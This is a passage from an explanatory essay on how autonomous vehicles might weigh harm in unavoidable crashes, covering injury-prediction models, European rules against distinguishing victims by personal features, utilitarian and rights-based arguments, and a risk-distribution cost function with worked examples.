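These scales all measure injuries that have already happened, but a planner has to predict them. The planner built by Geisslinger and colleagues does this in two steps, and the first uses ordinary mechanics.

What injures people in a collision is mostly the sudden change in their speed. For road user A, hit by road user B, the model calculates this change as:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

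Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which the two approach each other. The fraction in front divides the shock between them, giving the lighter one the larger share.

Two 1,500 kg cars meet head-on at 15 and 10 metres per second. The angle is 180 degrees, so the square root is 15 + 10 = 25 m/s. The masses are equal, so the fraction is one half and each car's velocity changes by 12.5 m/s. We can check this by assuming the wrecks stick together. By conservation of momentum, they move off at 2.5 m/s in the faster car's original direction. That car has gone from 15 to 2.5 m/s, and the other has gone from 10 m/s one way to 2.5 m/s the other way, so both have changed by 12.5 m/s.

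If the slower car is replaced with a 12,000 kg truck, the closing speed is still 25 m/s, but the remaining car's speed changes by 12,000 / 13,500 of that (about 0.89), or about 22 m/s. The truck's speed changes by less than 3 m/s. The car's passengers are in far more danger than before, and the truck driver is in much less.

The second step turns the change in speed into a harm score between 0 and 1:

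H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

This is an S-shaped logistic curve that stays near 0 at low speeds, climbs steeply at intermediate speeds and levels off near 1 at high speeds. The score represents the probability of a MAIS3+ injury, which means the person's worst injury is serious, severe, critical or fatal. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients *c* to American crash records, with one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians, cyclists and others not enclosed by a vehicle. The last coefficient depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact.

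With the invented coefficients c₀ = 5, c₁ = 0.3 and c_area = 0, a 12.5 m/s change in the car's speed gives a harm score of 0.22, and a 22 m/s change gives about 0.84. The harm score almost quadruples although the change in speed does not quite double. The truck driver's score is below 0.02.

Crash data can easily introduce unintended bias. The researchers made the impact areas symmetrical to reduce a bias against front-seat passengers. Many cars in the records presumably had nobody in that seat, so the data understated the harm from impacts on that side. A planner trained on the raw records might have chosen impacts on the passenger's side for that reason.

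The model leaves out property damage because its designers thought personal injury must clearly come first. It also leaves out age, gender and quality of life. The designers deliberately avoided deciding whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for the rest of their life, but leaving the two unranked makes them equal in the planner. A broken thigh and a death both count as MAIS3+, so a crash that is certain to break someone's thigh gets the same score as one that is certain to kill them. On FMCSA's scale, the death would be nearly ten times as bad.

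Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, compare even less similar things. In their scenario, a car with two occupants can either hit a rigid barrier or steer into two pedestrians. It brakes in both cases, but because it starts at 20 m/s only ten metres away, it still hits at 17.3 m/s (62 km/h). They predict the danger to the pedestrians from the impact speed, and the danger to the occupants from how far the front of the car crumples. For the Toyota they model, they treat crumpling of less than 59 centimetres as low risk, because the crumple zone absorbs the impact before the cabin deforms.

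Impact speed in metres per second and vehicle damage in centimetres of crumpling can't be compared directly. Pickering and Burnham therefore convert each into a "utility cost" with a function of the same general form, using fuzzy logic, a technique for turning loose categories such as "low" and "high" into numbers. The car then steers towards the outcome with the lower utility cost. They value everyone equally and hold the pedestrians' age fixed, although they list age among the factors in survival. The simulation can predict how far the car will crumple, but a person has to decide what impact speed is as bad as 59 centimetres of crumpling.

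### Helmets and safe cars

Goodall pointed out that a car that minimises damage would do things that many people find unfair, even if it could accurately estimate how badly each possible crash would hurt each person.

If harm is measured in money, a car that must hit one of two vehicles hits the cheaper one. If the crash is likely to be serious, it hits the one with the better safety rating, because the people inside will probably suffer less. If it must hit one of two motorcyclists, it hits the one wearing a helmet. In the last two cases, people are more likely to be hit because they bought protection.

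Only the case of the cheaper vehicle depends on measuring harm in dollars. A programmer can remove it by leaving repair bills out of the function, as Geisslinger and colleagues did. The helmet case is harder. If a crash would kill a rider with a helmet with a probability of 20% and a rider without one with a probability of 30%, the helmeted rider is the better target on any scale that counts deaths, whether the unit is a dollar, a QALY or a grade of injury. More accurate estimates do not solve this problem. The car avoids targeting the rider for wearing a helmet only if its utility function ignores helmets or includes a penalty for exploiting someone's precautions.

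A consequentialist also has a reason to add such a penalty. If cars were programmed to hit riders with helmets rather than those without, riders would have less reason to wear them, and more might die in the many crashes that involve no self-driving car. How much this matters depends on how often cars would face that choice. If they faced it once in a billion kilometres, few riders would change their habits.

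A car could also use crash records to estimate how likely each person is to die. Goodall cites an analysis of fatal crashes in the United States by the safety researcher Leonard Evans, which compares the drivers when two cars collide. A woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. A driver who is alone is 14% more likely to die than one with a passenger, because the passenger's weight makes the car heavier. A car with face recognition could estimate some of these factors and adjust its choice. Goodall expected many people to find this disturbing.

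The choice of scale can also change which driver the car hits. Suppose it must hit one of two identical vehicles, one driven by a 20-year-old with 60 years left to live and the other by a 70-year-old with 15. The crash would have a 10% chance of killing the younger driver and a 30% chance of killing the older one. If the car minimises expected deaths, it hits the 20-year-old. If it minimises expected years of life lost, it hits the 70-year-old, because the expected loss is 4.5 years, compared with 6 for the 20-year-old. Both functions take age into account, but the first favours the older driver and the second favours the younger one.

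### What the law excludes

European lawmakers have mostly forbidden self-driving cars to take people's personal features into account. The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives, set out twenty guidelines. Guideline 7 requires the car to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. Guideline 9 strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features" in an unavoidable accident, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution.

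Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 turned part of this into law. Cars with an autonomous driving function need an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If harm to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, contains nearly the same ban. It adds that the car may not put its passengers' lives above those of people outside it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026, mainly to allow for cars that park themselves, and left the ban unchanged.

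Rules elsewhere are newer or more general. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The regulations set common safety requirements and a shared method for checking that vehicles meet them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

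Read literally, the European ban on "any distinction" in guideline 9 rules out two different uses of age. A programmer could value a 70-year-old's life less than a 20-year-old's, which is a judgement about worth. Or the programmer could value the two lives equally but predict, correctly, that the older driver is more likely to die, which is a medical fact. Both adjustments multiply the same term in the formula.

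The second exclusion can lead to more deaths. In the example with the two drivers, a car that ignores age has no reason to prefer either vehicle. If it chooses at random, it kills someone in 20% of such crashes. A car that used the ages to minimise deaths would kill someone in 10% of them, always a young driver. Defenders of the ban can reply that young people should not have to bear all of that risk just because they are more likely to survive a crash. For now the problem is mostly theoretical because, as Hölzer noted, current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age.

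The EU regulation also says that a car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take the vulnerability of road users into account. Separate harm curves for pedestrians and drivers fit this rule well, because being outside a car is hardly a personal characteristic. Helmets are a less clear case. A helmet is equipment, so the ban may not cover it, and a rider without one is plainly more vulnerable. A manufacturer could read the vulnerability rule as a reason to spare the bareheaded rider, which is the result Goodall objected to. The regulation's definitions do not include "personal characteristics", so this remains a matter of interpretation.

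### Weights that nobody calls moral

Software that trades safety against anything else contains a rate of exchange between the two, even if the company never wrote down what a life or an injury is worth and nobody thought of the rate as a moral judgement.

Google's patent *Consideration of Risks in Active Sensing for an Autonomous Vehicle* (2014) has a clear example. A car is waiting behind a large truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. It could see better from another position, but moving there carries some risk. The patent gives each bad event a magnitude and a probability, and multiplies them to get a penalty. These are five of the events in its table:

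| Bad event | Probability | Magnitude | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large truck hits the car | 0.01% | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 0.01% | 20,000 | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left-hand lane hits the car from behind | 0.03% | 10,000 | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 0.001% | 100,000 | 1 |
| The car loses the camera's view from its current position | 10% | 10 | 1 |

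This is Goodall's formula for expected harm with numbers filled in. Hitting a pedestrian counts as five times as bad as colliding with an oncoming vehicle and 10,000 times as bad as losing a camera view. The last two rows have the same penalty, so the car should treat a one-in-100,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian and a one-in-ten chance of losing the view as equally bad. The patent's figures are illustrative and need not match those in any real car, but a car that made this decision in the same way would still need figures of its own.

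In other systems, the rate is harder to find. Researchers often train driving software by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a reward function awards points for good driving and deducts them for bad. Suppose it awards one point per metre and deducts 1,000 for a crash, a figure the programmers may have chosen only because it looked large. A car that crashes every two kilometres earns 2,000 points between crashes and loses 1,000 at each one, so it scores higher than a parked car. The break-even point is one crash per kilometre.

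In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated this break-even point for reward functions published by other researchers. Most of those functions score driving above staying put even at crash rates higher than those the paper estimates for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. The designers surely did not think this was acceptable, but they had set a penalty for crashes without checking what it implied, which takes only a simple division.

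Public authorities do something similar. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that authorities setting a town's speed limit implicitly weigh the risk people will accept against the flow of traffic. Hardly any town has a limit of 10 km/h, although it would save lives.

### Whether a forced choice proves that a common scale exists

None of this shows that the rates are correct, or even that a correct rate exists. Two goods are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures both, but they may still be comparable. We can know that a death is worse than a scratched bumper without knowing how many times worse it is.

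When a car must hit either the barrier or the pedestrians, its choice does not show that the harms were already on one scale. A single choice is consistent with countless different scales, and a car choosing at random would also hit one or the other. Even a long series of choices that satisfied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would only determine a scale that describes how the car behaves, and a programmer could have chosen every number in it arbitrarily.

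There is also an argument that some harms lack a common scale. Suppose one crash would paralyse a cyclist and another would blind a passenger, and after careful thought we cannot say that either is worse. If the two were equally bad, any small improvement to one would make it the better outcome. Yet if the first crash also spared the cyclist a bruised wrist, most people would still be unable to say which crash was worse. So the two crashes are not equally bad, even though neither is worse.

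The philosopher Joseph Raz took this pattern as the mark of incommensurability. Ruth Chang thinks such options can still be compared, and calls them "on a par". A sceptic can reply that one of the injuries is worse and we don't know which, so a scale exists but nobody can place injuries on it precisely. The sceptic may be right, but we couldn't find out from a car's behaviour, which would be the same either way.

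The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving describes a dilemma as a choice between two evils "between which there can be no trade-off". In guideline 9 it forbids offsetting one victim against another, but accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Such programming has to count injuries, so people who refuse to put lives on a scale may still want a car that behaves partly as if they had.

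As with the severity scores on the bridge, an uncertain rate does not always change the decision. Suppose reasonable people think a death is between 5 and 20 times as bad as a serious injury. One trajectory carries a 2% chance of a death, and another carries an 8% chance of a serious injury. The second is better if a death is more than four times as bad, so it is better across the whole range. If its chance of a serious injury is 15% instead, the break-even rate is 7.5, and the choice depends on where in the range the true rate lies. At FMCSA's rate of about 9.5, the second trajectory is better, while at a rate of 6, the first is better.

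Somebody then has to pick a rate, which is partly a convention, like the side of the road a country drives on. Goodall wanted developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists to agree on such standards openly, mainly so that carmakers could not quietly favour their own passengers. Publishing the rate would also let other people do the kind of division Knox and colleagues did, before the car is on the road.

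## The argument for minimising expected harm

Publishing the rate of exchange between deaths and injuries would let outsiders check a car's arithmetic. It would not explain why the car should try to minimise the total in the first place. The consequentialist argument for doing so has five steps:

1. The car will do something in a crash, so some ranking of outcomes is in force, whether or not anyone chose it.
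2. Each person's harm counts equally.
3. Less total harm is better than more.
4. When outcomes are uncertain, the right choice is the one with the least expected harm.
5. Nothing else affects which choice is right.

Suppose a car with one passenger cannot stop in time. It can hit a barrier, which would kill the passenger, or carry on and kill five pedestrians. Anyone who accepts all five steps of the argument must say the car should hit the barrier.

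*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues against any ethics settings, whether chosen by owners or imposed by law. But leaving the settings out still decides who is hit, as Hölzer's default of braking does, and in this case it is the five pedestrians. It is therefore hard to deny that some ranking is always in force. This gives no reason to prefer minimising harm, though, because a car that always protected its passenger would also be following a ranking.

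### What people would agree to before the crash

The best argument for counting everyone equally and adding up the harm is based on what people would agree to in advance. The economist John Harsanyi published a general version in 1953, in which you choose between two ways of running a society without knowing which of its members you will be. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes his condition from a 1955 paper, that you have "an equal probability of being put in the place of any individual". This imagined ignorance is now usually called a veil of ignorance, after John Rawls.

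If there are N people, you have a 1/N chance of being each of them, so your expected utility is:

EU = Σ (1/N) · Uᵢ

Here Uᵢ is the utility of being person *i*. The result is the average utility of all N people. Someone who only wants the best prospects for themselves will therefore choose the option with the highest average utility, which also has the highest total if the number of people is fixed.

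If none of the six people in the barrier crash knows who will be the passenger, each has a one-in-six chance of dying if the car hits the barrier and a five-in-six chance if it carries on. All six would therefore choose the barrier.

The argument also works when the outcomes are uncertain. If hitting the barrier has a 40% chance of killing the passenger, and carrying on has a 30% chance of killing each pedestrian, the expected numbers of deaths are 0.4 and 1.5. Averaged over the six people, the risk of death is 6.7% if the car hits the barrier and 25% if it carries on.

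Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White discuss in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018) how the philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Gogoll and Müller first ask what would happen if each owner could choose their car's crash rule.

An invented town of a million people illustrates the problem. Everyone walks equally often, and half of them also ride in self-driving cars. Each year these cars face 20 forced choices, far more than a real town would see. In ten, a car must kill either its only passenger or five pedestrians. In the other ten, it must kill either its four passengers or one pedestrian. The table shows what happens if every car follows the same rule.

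| Rule for every car | Deaths a year | Yearly risk to a rider | Yearly risk to someone who never rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 20 | 30 in a million | 10 in a million |
| Protect passengers first | 60 | 60 in a million | 60 in a million |
| Protect pedestrians first | 50 | 100 in a million | 0 |

Riders are much safer if all cars minimise deaths than if all cars protect their passengers. But suppose each rider can choose. Switching to a passenger-first car removes a rider's 20-in-a-million risk of dying as a passenger. It doesn't change their risk of dying as a pedestrian, which depends on everyone else's cars. A rider's total risk per million is then:

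- 10 if they alone have a passenger-first car
- 30 if everyone's car minimises deaths
- 60 if everyone has a passenger-first car
- 80 if theirs is the only car that minimises deaths.

Whatever cars other people choose, a passenger-first car lowers its rider's risk by 20 in a million. But if everyone chooses one for this reason, each person's risk is 60 in a million instead of 30. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Klampfer (2022), in *Etične in politične dileme programiranja samovoznih avtomobilov za odločanje o neizogibni škodi* (roughly, "ethical and political dilemmas of programming self-driving cars to decide about unavoidable harm"), ranks the four cases in the same order. Gogoll and Müller conclude that even selfish people should want the law to require every car to minimise harm.

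### People who never ride

Half the people in the town know they will never be passengers. For them, minimising deaths is much better than protecting passengers first, but protecting pedestrians first is better still, because it eliminates their risk. They have no selfish reason to give that up to make passengers safer.

The agreement argument therefore works well against passenger-first cars, which leave both groups worse off than cars that minimise deaths, but not against cars that never sacrifice a pedestrian, because with those cars one group gains what the other loses.

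The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving put a similar condition on the argument. It thought programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justifiable if this "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". Before anyone knew who the victims would be, the rule would then have been in their interest too. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. It still kept its ban on offsetting victims against one another.

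The town doesn't meet the condition as the Commission worded it. Replacing passenger-first cars with ones that minimise deaths cuts the risk by half for riders and by five sixths for everyone else. Failing the condition seems a poor reason to reject this change, since everyone benefits. Replacing pedestrian-first cars is different, because people who never ride go from no risk to some.

Harsanyi's version of the argument avoids this objection. As Hübner and White point out, he uses ignorance as a moral constraint, while Gogoll and Müller treat it as a fact about people who can't predict their own accidents. For Harsanyi, people who never ride must choose as if they did not know this, because it would be unfair to favour a rule just because it suits them. But the argument then assumes equal treatment from the start instead of deriving it from self-interest.

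Harsanyi's social-aggregation theorem, which doesn't require anyone to be ignorant, assumes that moral judgements and each person's interests both follow expected utility theory. It also assumes *ex-ante Pareto*: an option that gives everyone prospects at least as good as another option does is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it also gives someone better prospects. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the theorem with an example about dividing fruit.

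We can apply their reasoning to a passenger and a cyclist. One manoeuvre has a 50% chance of injuring both and a 50% chance of injuring neither. Another is certain to injure exactly one of them, with equal chances of either. Each person has a 50% risk in both cases, so by ex-ante Pareto the manoeuvres are equally good. Writing H for harm, this means:

0.5 · H(both) = 0.5 · H(passenger) + 0.5 · H(cyclist)

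Doubling each side shows that the harm of injuring both people is the sum of the two separate harms. This is a strong reason to combine harms by adding them. But the theorem allows each person's utility to have a different weight, so a car that counted its passenger double would still satisfy it, and equal weights need a separate argument. Critics also reject ex-ante Pareto for uncertain prospects, some of them because they care how fairly harm is shared.

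### Whether the numbers count

The philosopher John Taurek denied that five deaths are worse than one. In his 1977 example, one person needs a whole dose of a drug to survive, while five others need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. He argued that each of the five would lose only their own life, and nobody would suffer the loss of five.

Klampfer sets out how someone could use this view to defend passenger-first cars, although he rejects the argument. If five deaths are no worse than one, the argument goes, a car does nothing wrong by saving its passenger instead of five pedestrians.

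Taurek's view helps carmakers less than this suggests, because he also claims that fairness requires a coin toss when we choose between strangers. Perhaps people who buy a car for themselves are entitled to favour their own lives. But the passenger and the pedestrians are all strangers to the manufacturer, so on his view it should build a car that tosses a coin.

Frances Kamm has a good reply to Taurek. Suppose the car must kill either its passenger or one pedestrian, and the two deaths would be equally bad. Now add a second pedestrian, who will die if the first one does. This makes hitting the pedestrians worse, because it is worse for the second pedestrian and better for nobody. So the deaths of two pedestrians are worse than the death of the passenger. Klampfer makes the related argument that if we could keep adding people to one side without their deaths ever becoming the worse outcome,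 their lives would not be counting equally.

Taurek could reply that the first two deaths are impossible to compare, like the cyclist's paralysis and the passenger's blindness, rather than equally bad. If so, a small addition of harm to one side need not make it the worse outcome. This is hard to believe when the addition is another person's death.

Kamm's argument compares only harms of the same size, but a severity function also adds up small harms until they outweigh a large one. On FMCSA's scale, a minor injury counts as 0.003 of a death, so 40 minor injuries from hard braking on a self-driving bus count as 0.12 of a death. The bus would therefore swerve to avoid those injuries even if swerving gave a cyclist a 10% chance of dying, which counts as 0.10 of a death. Someone who agrees that five deaths are worse than one can still think this is wrong, but they would have to reject the third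 step as the formula uses it or give minor injuries a much lower weight.

### What a carmaker owes its passengers

Goodall thought ethics would probably require a car to value everyone equally, but noted that manufacturers have a reason to favour passengers. Few people want to buy a car that might protect a stranger instead of their family. He warned that a carmaker could hide a preference for passengers inside a neural network, where outsiders might discover it only by studying crash trends over a long period.

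There is also a moral argument for favouring passengers. They have paid the carmaker and trusted it with their lives, and we usually think people owe more to those in their care. A doctor, for example, may spend all afternoon with one patient while strangers elsewhere need help.

But the doctor may not take a stranger's kidney to save that patient. Special duties usually require giving someone extra help, but rarely permit harming others to do so. A carmaker can therefore spend as much as it likes on airbags for its passengers, but this doesn't show that its cars may protect those passengers by steering into pedestrians. Calling the car an extension of the passenger's body, with a right to self-defence, does little to justify this either. Self-defence normally justifies force against an attacker, and the pedestrians have not attacked anyone.

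Klampfer points out that passenger-first cars would make their riders safer by increasing the risk to people who had no say in the purchase. He admits that most countries allow large SUVs, which have a similar effect. He proposes minimising total harm with a slight bias towards oneself, as long as the result is just and fair.

He doesn't say how large a "slight" bias is. If the passenger's life counted 1.5 times as much as a pedestrian's, the car would save its passenger rather than one pedestrian, but would still hit the barrier to save two or more. The bias would act mainly as a tie-breaker, but it would probably still break the EU regulation that forbids a car to put its passengers' lives above those of people outside it.

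The Ethics Commission was more sympathetic to passengers. It held that nobody has a duty to sacrifice their own life for others, and that protecting oneself does not automatically come second to protecting innocent people. This is a reason not to demand that a driver steer off a cliff, but it is less clear that the same principle gives a passenger a claim on how a company programs its cars.

### Killing, letting die and bystanders

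Most critics of consequentialism reject the last step, that nothing except harm affects what is right. In the paper that introduced the trolley problem, Philippa Foot compared two ways of saving five patients. In one, a doctor gives them a drug that a sixth patient needs, as in Taurek's example. In the other, the doctor kills the sixth patient and transplants his organs. Either way one person dies and five live, but Foot thought only the first was permissible.

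She distinguishes *negative rights*, which are rights not to be harmed by others, from *positive rights*, which are rights to their help. The choice about the drug involves only positive rights, so the doctor may help the larger number. The transplant would satisfy five people's positive rights by violating one person's negative right. Negative rights usually take priority over positive rights when the stakes are similar, however many people need help.

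The transplant case is also a problem for the agreement argument. In 1975 the philosopher John Harris imagined a "survival lottery" for a society that has perfected organ transplants. Whenever two or more patients need organs and none are available, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person to save the patients. Everyone is more likely to need an organ than to lose the lottery, so agreeing to it lowers each person's risk of death. Hübner and White argue that the same reasoning supports cars that minimise harm. If this reasoning can't justify the lottery, it must be incomplete.

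They think a distinction is missing between people who are already involved in a crash and people who are not. A car may minimise harm among those involved, but it may not drive into a pedestrian on the pavement or a customer in a café to save them. On this view, the car with one passenger should still hit the barrier to avoid the five pedestrians. If a café customer were there instead of the barrier, the car should stay on course, even though five people would die instead of one. The Ethics Commission has a similar rule that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

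Hübner and White offer two ways to decide who is involved. The first follows Foot and counts people as uninvolved if they would be unharmed were the car to take no action. The second follows Judith Jarvis Thomson, who asked what claims people have against each other. In one of her examples, the five people on the trolley's track are workmen who know the danger and receive extra pay for it. The person on the side track is a picnicker whom the mayor invited there with a promise of safety. Thomson thought the mayor should not turn the trolley towards the picnicker. By this standard, people are uninvolved if they could reasonably expect to be safe where they were and had not chosen to take part in traffic.

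These two tests can give opposite answers. A driver in the next lane would be unharmed if the car did not swerve, so Foot's test counts the driver as uninvolved. But the driver chose to be in traffic, so Thomson's test counts them as involved. If a car is already skidding towards someone on the pavement, that person is involved by Foot's test and uninvolved by Thomson's. Hübner and White leave open which test to use, but a programmer would have to pick one.

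Foot's test has a further problem, which Hübner and White recognise. Foot thought that the driver of a runaway trolley should turn it towards the one person, because the driver will kill someone either way and should kill as few as possible. A self-driving car that is about to hit five pedestrians is much more like the driver than like a bystander at a switch. Hübner and White reply that the algorithm's designer is more like the bystander. This is not very convincing, because the designer works for the company that put the car on the road. The reply is more plausible on Goodall's bridge, where the danger comes from the bus.

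Thomson's test avoids this problem and can take account of fault. Klampfer asks whether it would be more unjust to hit two older women crossing on a green light or two teenagers crossing on red. Someone who thinks only harm matters has to treat the colour of the light as irrelevant, except for its effect on how people behave in future.

Consequentialists can reply that any protection for uninvolved people must have a limit. If a car could avoid killing 50 people by hitting one café customer, few of us would be sure that it should stay on course. A finite penalty for hitting someone uninvolved would set such a limit, but the car would then no longer be minimising expected harm.

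### Acts and rules

Some consequentialists would protect bystanders for a different reason. *Act consequentialists* think the right act is the one with the best consequences in the situation at hand. *Rule consequentialists* think it is the one that follows the rules whose general adoption would have the best consequences.

Suppose that letting cars swerve onto the pavement would save ten lives a year in crashes, but would also make people afraid to walk beside busy roads, so that more people drove and the extra traffic killed 15 more people a year. Allowing this would cause five more deaths a year overall, even if every individual swerve saved lives. A car that minimised harm one crash at a time would still swerve, because no single swerve noticeably changes how many people walk, but a rule consequentialist would ban cars from the pavement.

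Hübner and White mention another benefit of fixed limits. Human drivers can predict a car that never swerves into the next lane more easily than one that recalculates the best outcome each time. Rule consequentialists can similarly reject the survival lottery because it would make people afraid to go near a hospital. Many critics find this unsatisfying because they think it is wrong to kill a healthy person for their organs even if nobody ever finds out.

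Act consequentialists object that it makes no sense to follow a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. If we add an exception for every such case, the rule turns back into "do whatever has the best consequences". But there is a practical reason to stop adding exceptions for cars, because the car has to recognise when one applies, and its sensors may not be able to count the people on the pavement.

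The distinction also matters less for software than for individual people. A programmer releases code that will run in thousands of cars, so an act consequentialist has to count its effects on the whole fleet and on everyone who reacts to it. Both kinds of consequentialist should therefore usually choose the same code. But the best code might not use the formula for expected harm. If banning certain manoeuvres leads to fewer deaths overall, a consequentialist should build cars that obey the bans.

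### Why safer cars do not settle the question

A separate consequentialist argument for putting self-driving cars on the road at all is that they crash less than people do. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan begin *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* by saying that everyone agrees autonomous cars ought to save lives. The German guidelines allow automated systems to be licensed only if they promise at least some reduction in harm.

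The evidence for this argument is now strong. According to Waymo's safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, they had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 82% fewer that caused any injury, 93% fewer that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

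These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo calculated them itself, but it used public crash reports and a method from peer-reviewed studies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of those studies. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has not yet driven far enough to publish a separate result for deaths. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures do not show how the cars compare with a careful, sober driver.

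None of this shows how a car should behave when it can't avoid a crash. The 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which leaves about three. Even if all three had involved a choice between victims, they would be far too few to show which rule the cars were following, let alone whether it was a good one.

More miles would not solve this, because the safety figures compare self-driving cars with human drivers, while a programmer choosing a crash rule has to compare two kinds of self-driving car. Suppose human drivers used to kill 500 people a year in the invented town, and the forced choices are the only fatal crashes left. Passenger-first cars would cut deaths by 88%, to 60, and cars that minimise deaths would cut them by 96%, to 20. Both reductions would look impressive, even though passenger-first cars would kill three times as many people.

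Checking the results for each group separately does not settle the matter either. Reed and colleagues (2021) quote an expert report for the European Commission, which recommends that automated vehicles not increase physical harm to their users or other road users compared with conventional driving. If riders and people who never ride each faced a risk of 500 in a million under conventional driving, all three rules in the table would pass this test.

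A consequentialist might have to choose between minimising harm in each crash and getting safer cars onto the road quickly. Surveys suggest that many people would not buy a car that might sacrifice them. Suppose the town could switch to passenger-first cars now, or wait a year for people to accept cars that minimise deaths. During that year, 500 people would die with human drivers, compared with 60 with passenger-first cars. The cars that minimise deaths would then save 40 more lives a year than passenger-first cars, so it would take 11 years to make up for the 440 extra deaths.

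## Who bears the harm: total risk against fair shares

The comparison between the two fleets adds up deaths regardless of who dies. A rule that killed 20 riders a year would score the same as one that killed 20 people who never ride. Adding up risks also ignores who bears them, so one person can bear a very large share of a low total.

Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, compares two ways of distributing risk between two people. In the first, one person has a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm, which counts as 1, and the other is in no danger. In the second, both have a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6. The total risk is 0.5 in the first option and 0.6 in the second. A planner that minimises total risk picks the first, although many people would prefer the second because it shares the danger.

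The same thing can happen across a whole road network. Hölzer warns that a system designed to reduce crashes could simply move danger from vehicle occupants to more vulnerable road users. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that when companies program cars for conflicts with human-driven vehicles, they should distribute risk fairly as well as reduce injuries and deaths. A planner can use this principle only if it is written as a formula.

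### From candidate paths to one cost

Geisslinger and colleagues built their planner to do this. Ten times a second, it generates candidate trajectories for the next two seconds by combining several sideways positions on the road with several target speeds. The risk to a pedestrian changes over those two seconds. The planner uses the highest value rather than the sum, because the chances of hitting the same pedestrian at successive moments are not independent.

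The planner then applies its ceiling on risk. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, the car comes up behind a slow scooter on a country road with trucks approaching in the other lane. The car overtakes if there is no ceiling, because the time it would lose behind the scooter outweighs the risk in the planner's calculation, but it stays behind when the ceiling is set at 0.0000001.

A ceiling limits the amount of risk but does not say how to divide up what is left. That is the job of the risk part of the cost function, which has four terms:

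J = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − w_B · J_R

- J_B is the *average risk*, the sum of everyone's risks divided by the number of road users. It ranks the trajectories in a given scene exactly as the plain sum does.
- J_E measures *inequality*. The planner takes the difference in risk between each pair of road users and averages these differences.
- J_M is the *worst possible harm* to anyone, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. The designers call this the maximin principle, after John Rawls's idea of making the worst position as good as possible.
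- J_R is a discount for *responsibility*. It multiplies each person's risk by a number *r* between 0 and 1, which is higher the more that person is to blame for the danger, and adds up the results.

The weights *w* determine how much each term matters.

### Three cyclists

An invented example shows how the first three terms interact. A car has to pass three cyclists, and nobody is to blame. To keep the sums short, we ignore the car's passengers and give each term a weight of 1.

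On trajectory 1, the car goes slowly but passes close to one of the cyclists. The three cyclists have a 5%, 5% and 20% chance of being hit, and a collision would cause a harm of 0.4, so their risks are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.08. On trajectory 2, the car keeps further away from that cyclist but goes faster. Each cyclist has a 7.5% chance of being hit, and a collision would cause a harm of 0.6, so each one's risk is 0.045.

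| Cost | Trajectory 1 | Trajectory 2 | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.040 | 0.045 | 1 |
| Average risk + inequality | 0.080 | 0.045 | 2 |
| All three terms, γ = 1 | 0.480 | 0.645 | 1 |
| All three terms, γ = 7 | 0.082 | 0.073 | 2 |

Trajectory 1 has the lower average. Its three pairs of cyclists differ by 0, 0.06 and 0.06, which adds 0.04 for inequality and puts trajectory 2 in front. The worst possible harm is 0.4 on trajectory 1 and 0.6 on trajectory 2. With an exponent of 1, this term outweighs the other two and puts trajectory 1 back in front. With an exponent of 7, the harms shrink to about 0.002 and 0.028, and trajectory 2 remains in front.

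The designers describe the exponent as a discount. Harm scores are usually much larger than risks, because a risk has already been multiplied by a small probability, and the exponent brings the two into a similar range. In this example, the exponent also determines which cyclist is in most danger. The result changes at an exponent of about 6.4, and nobody has a moral intuition about whether the exponent should be 6 or 7.

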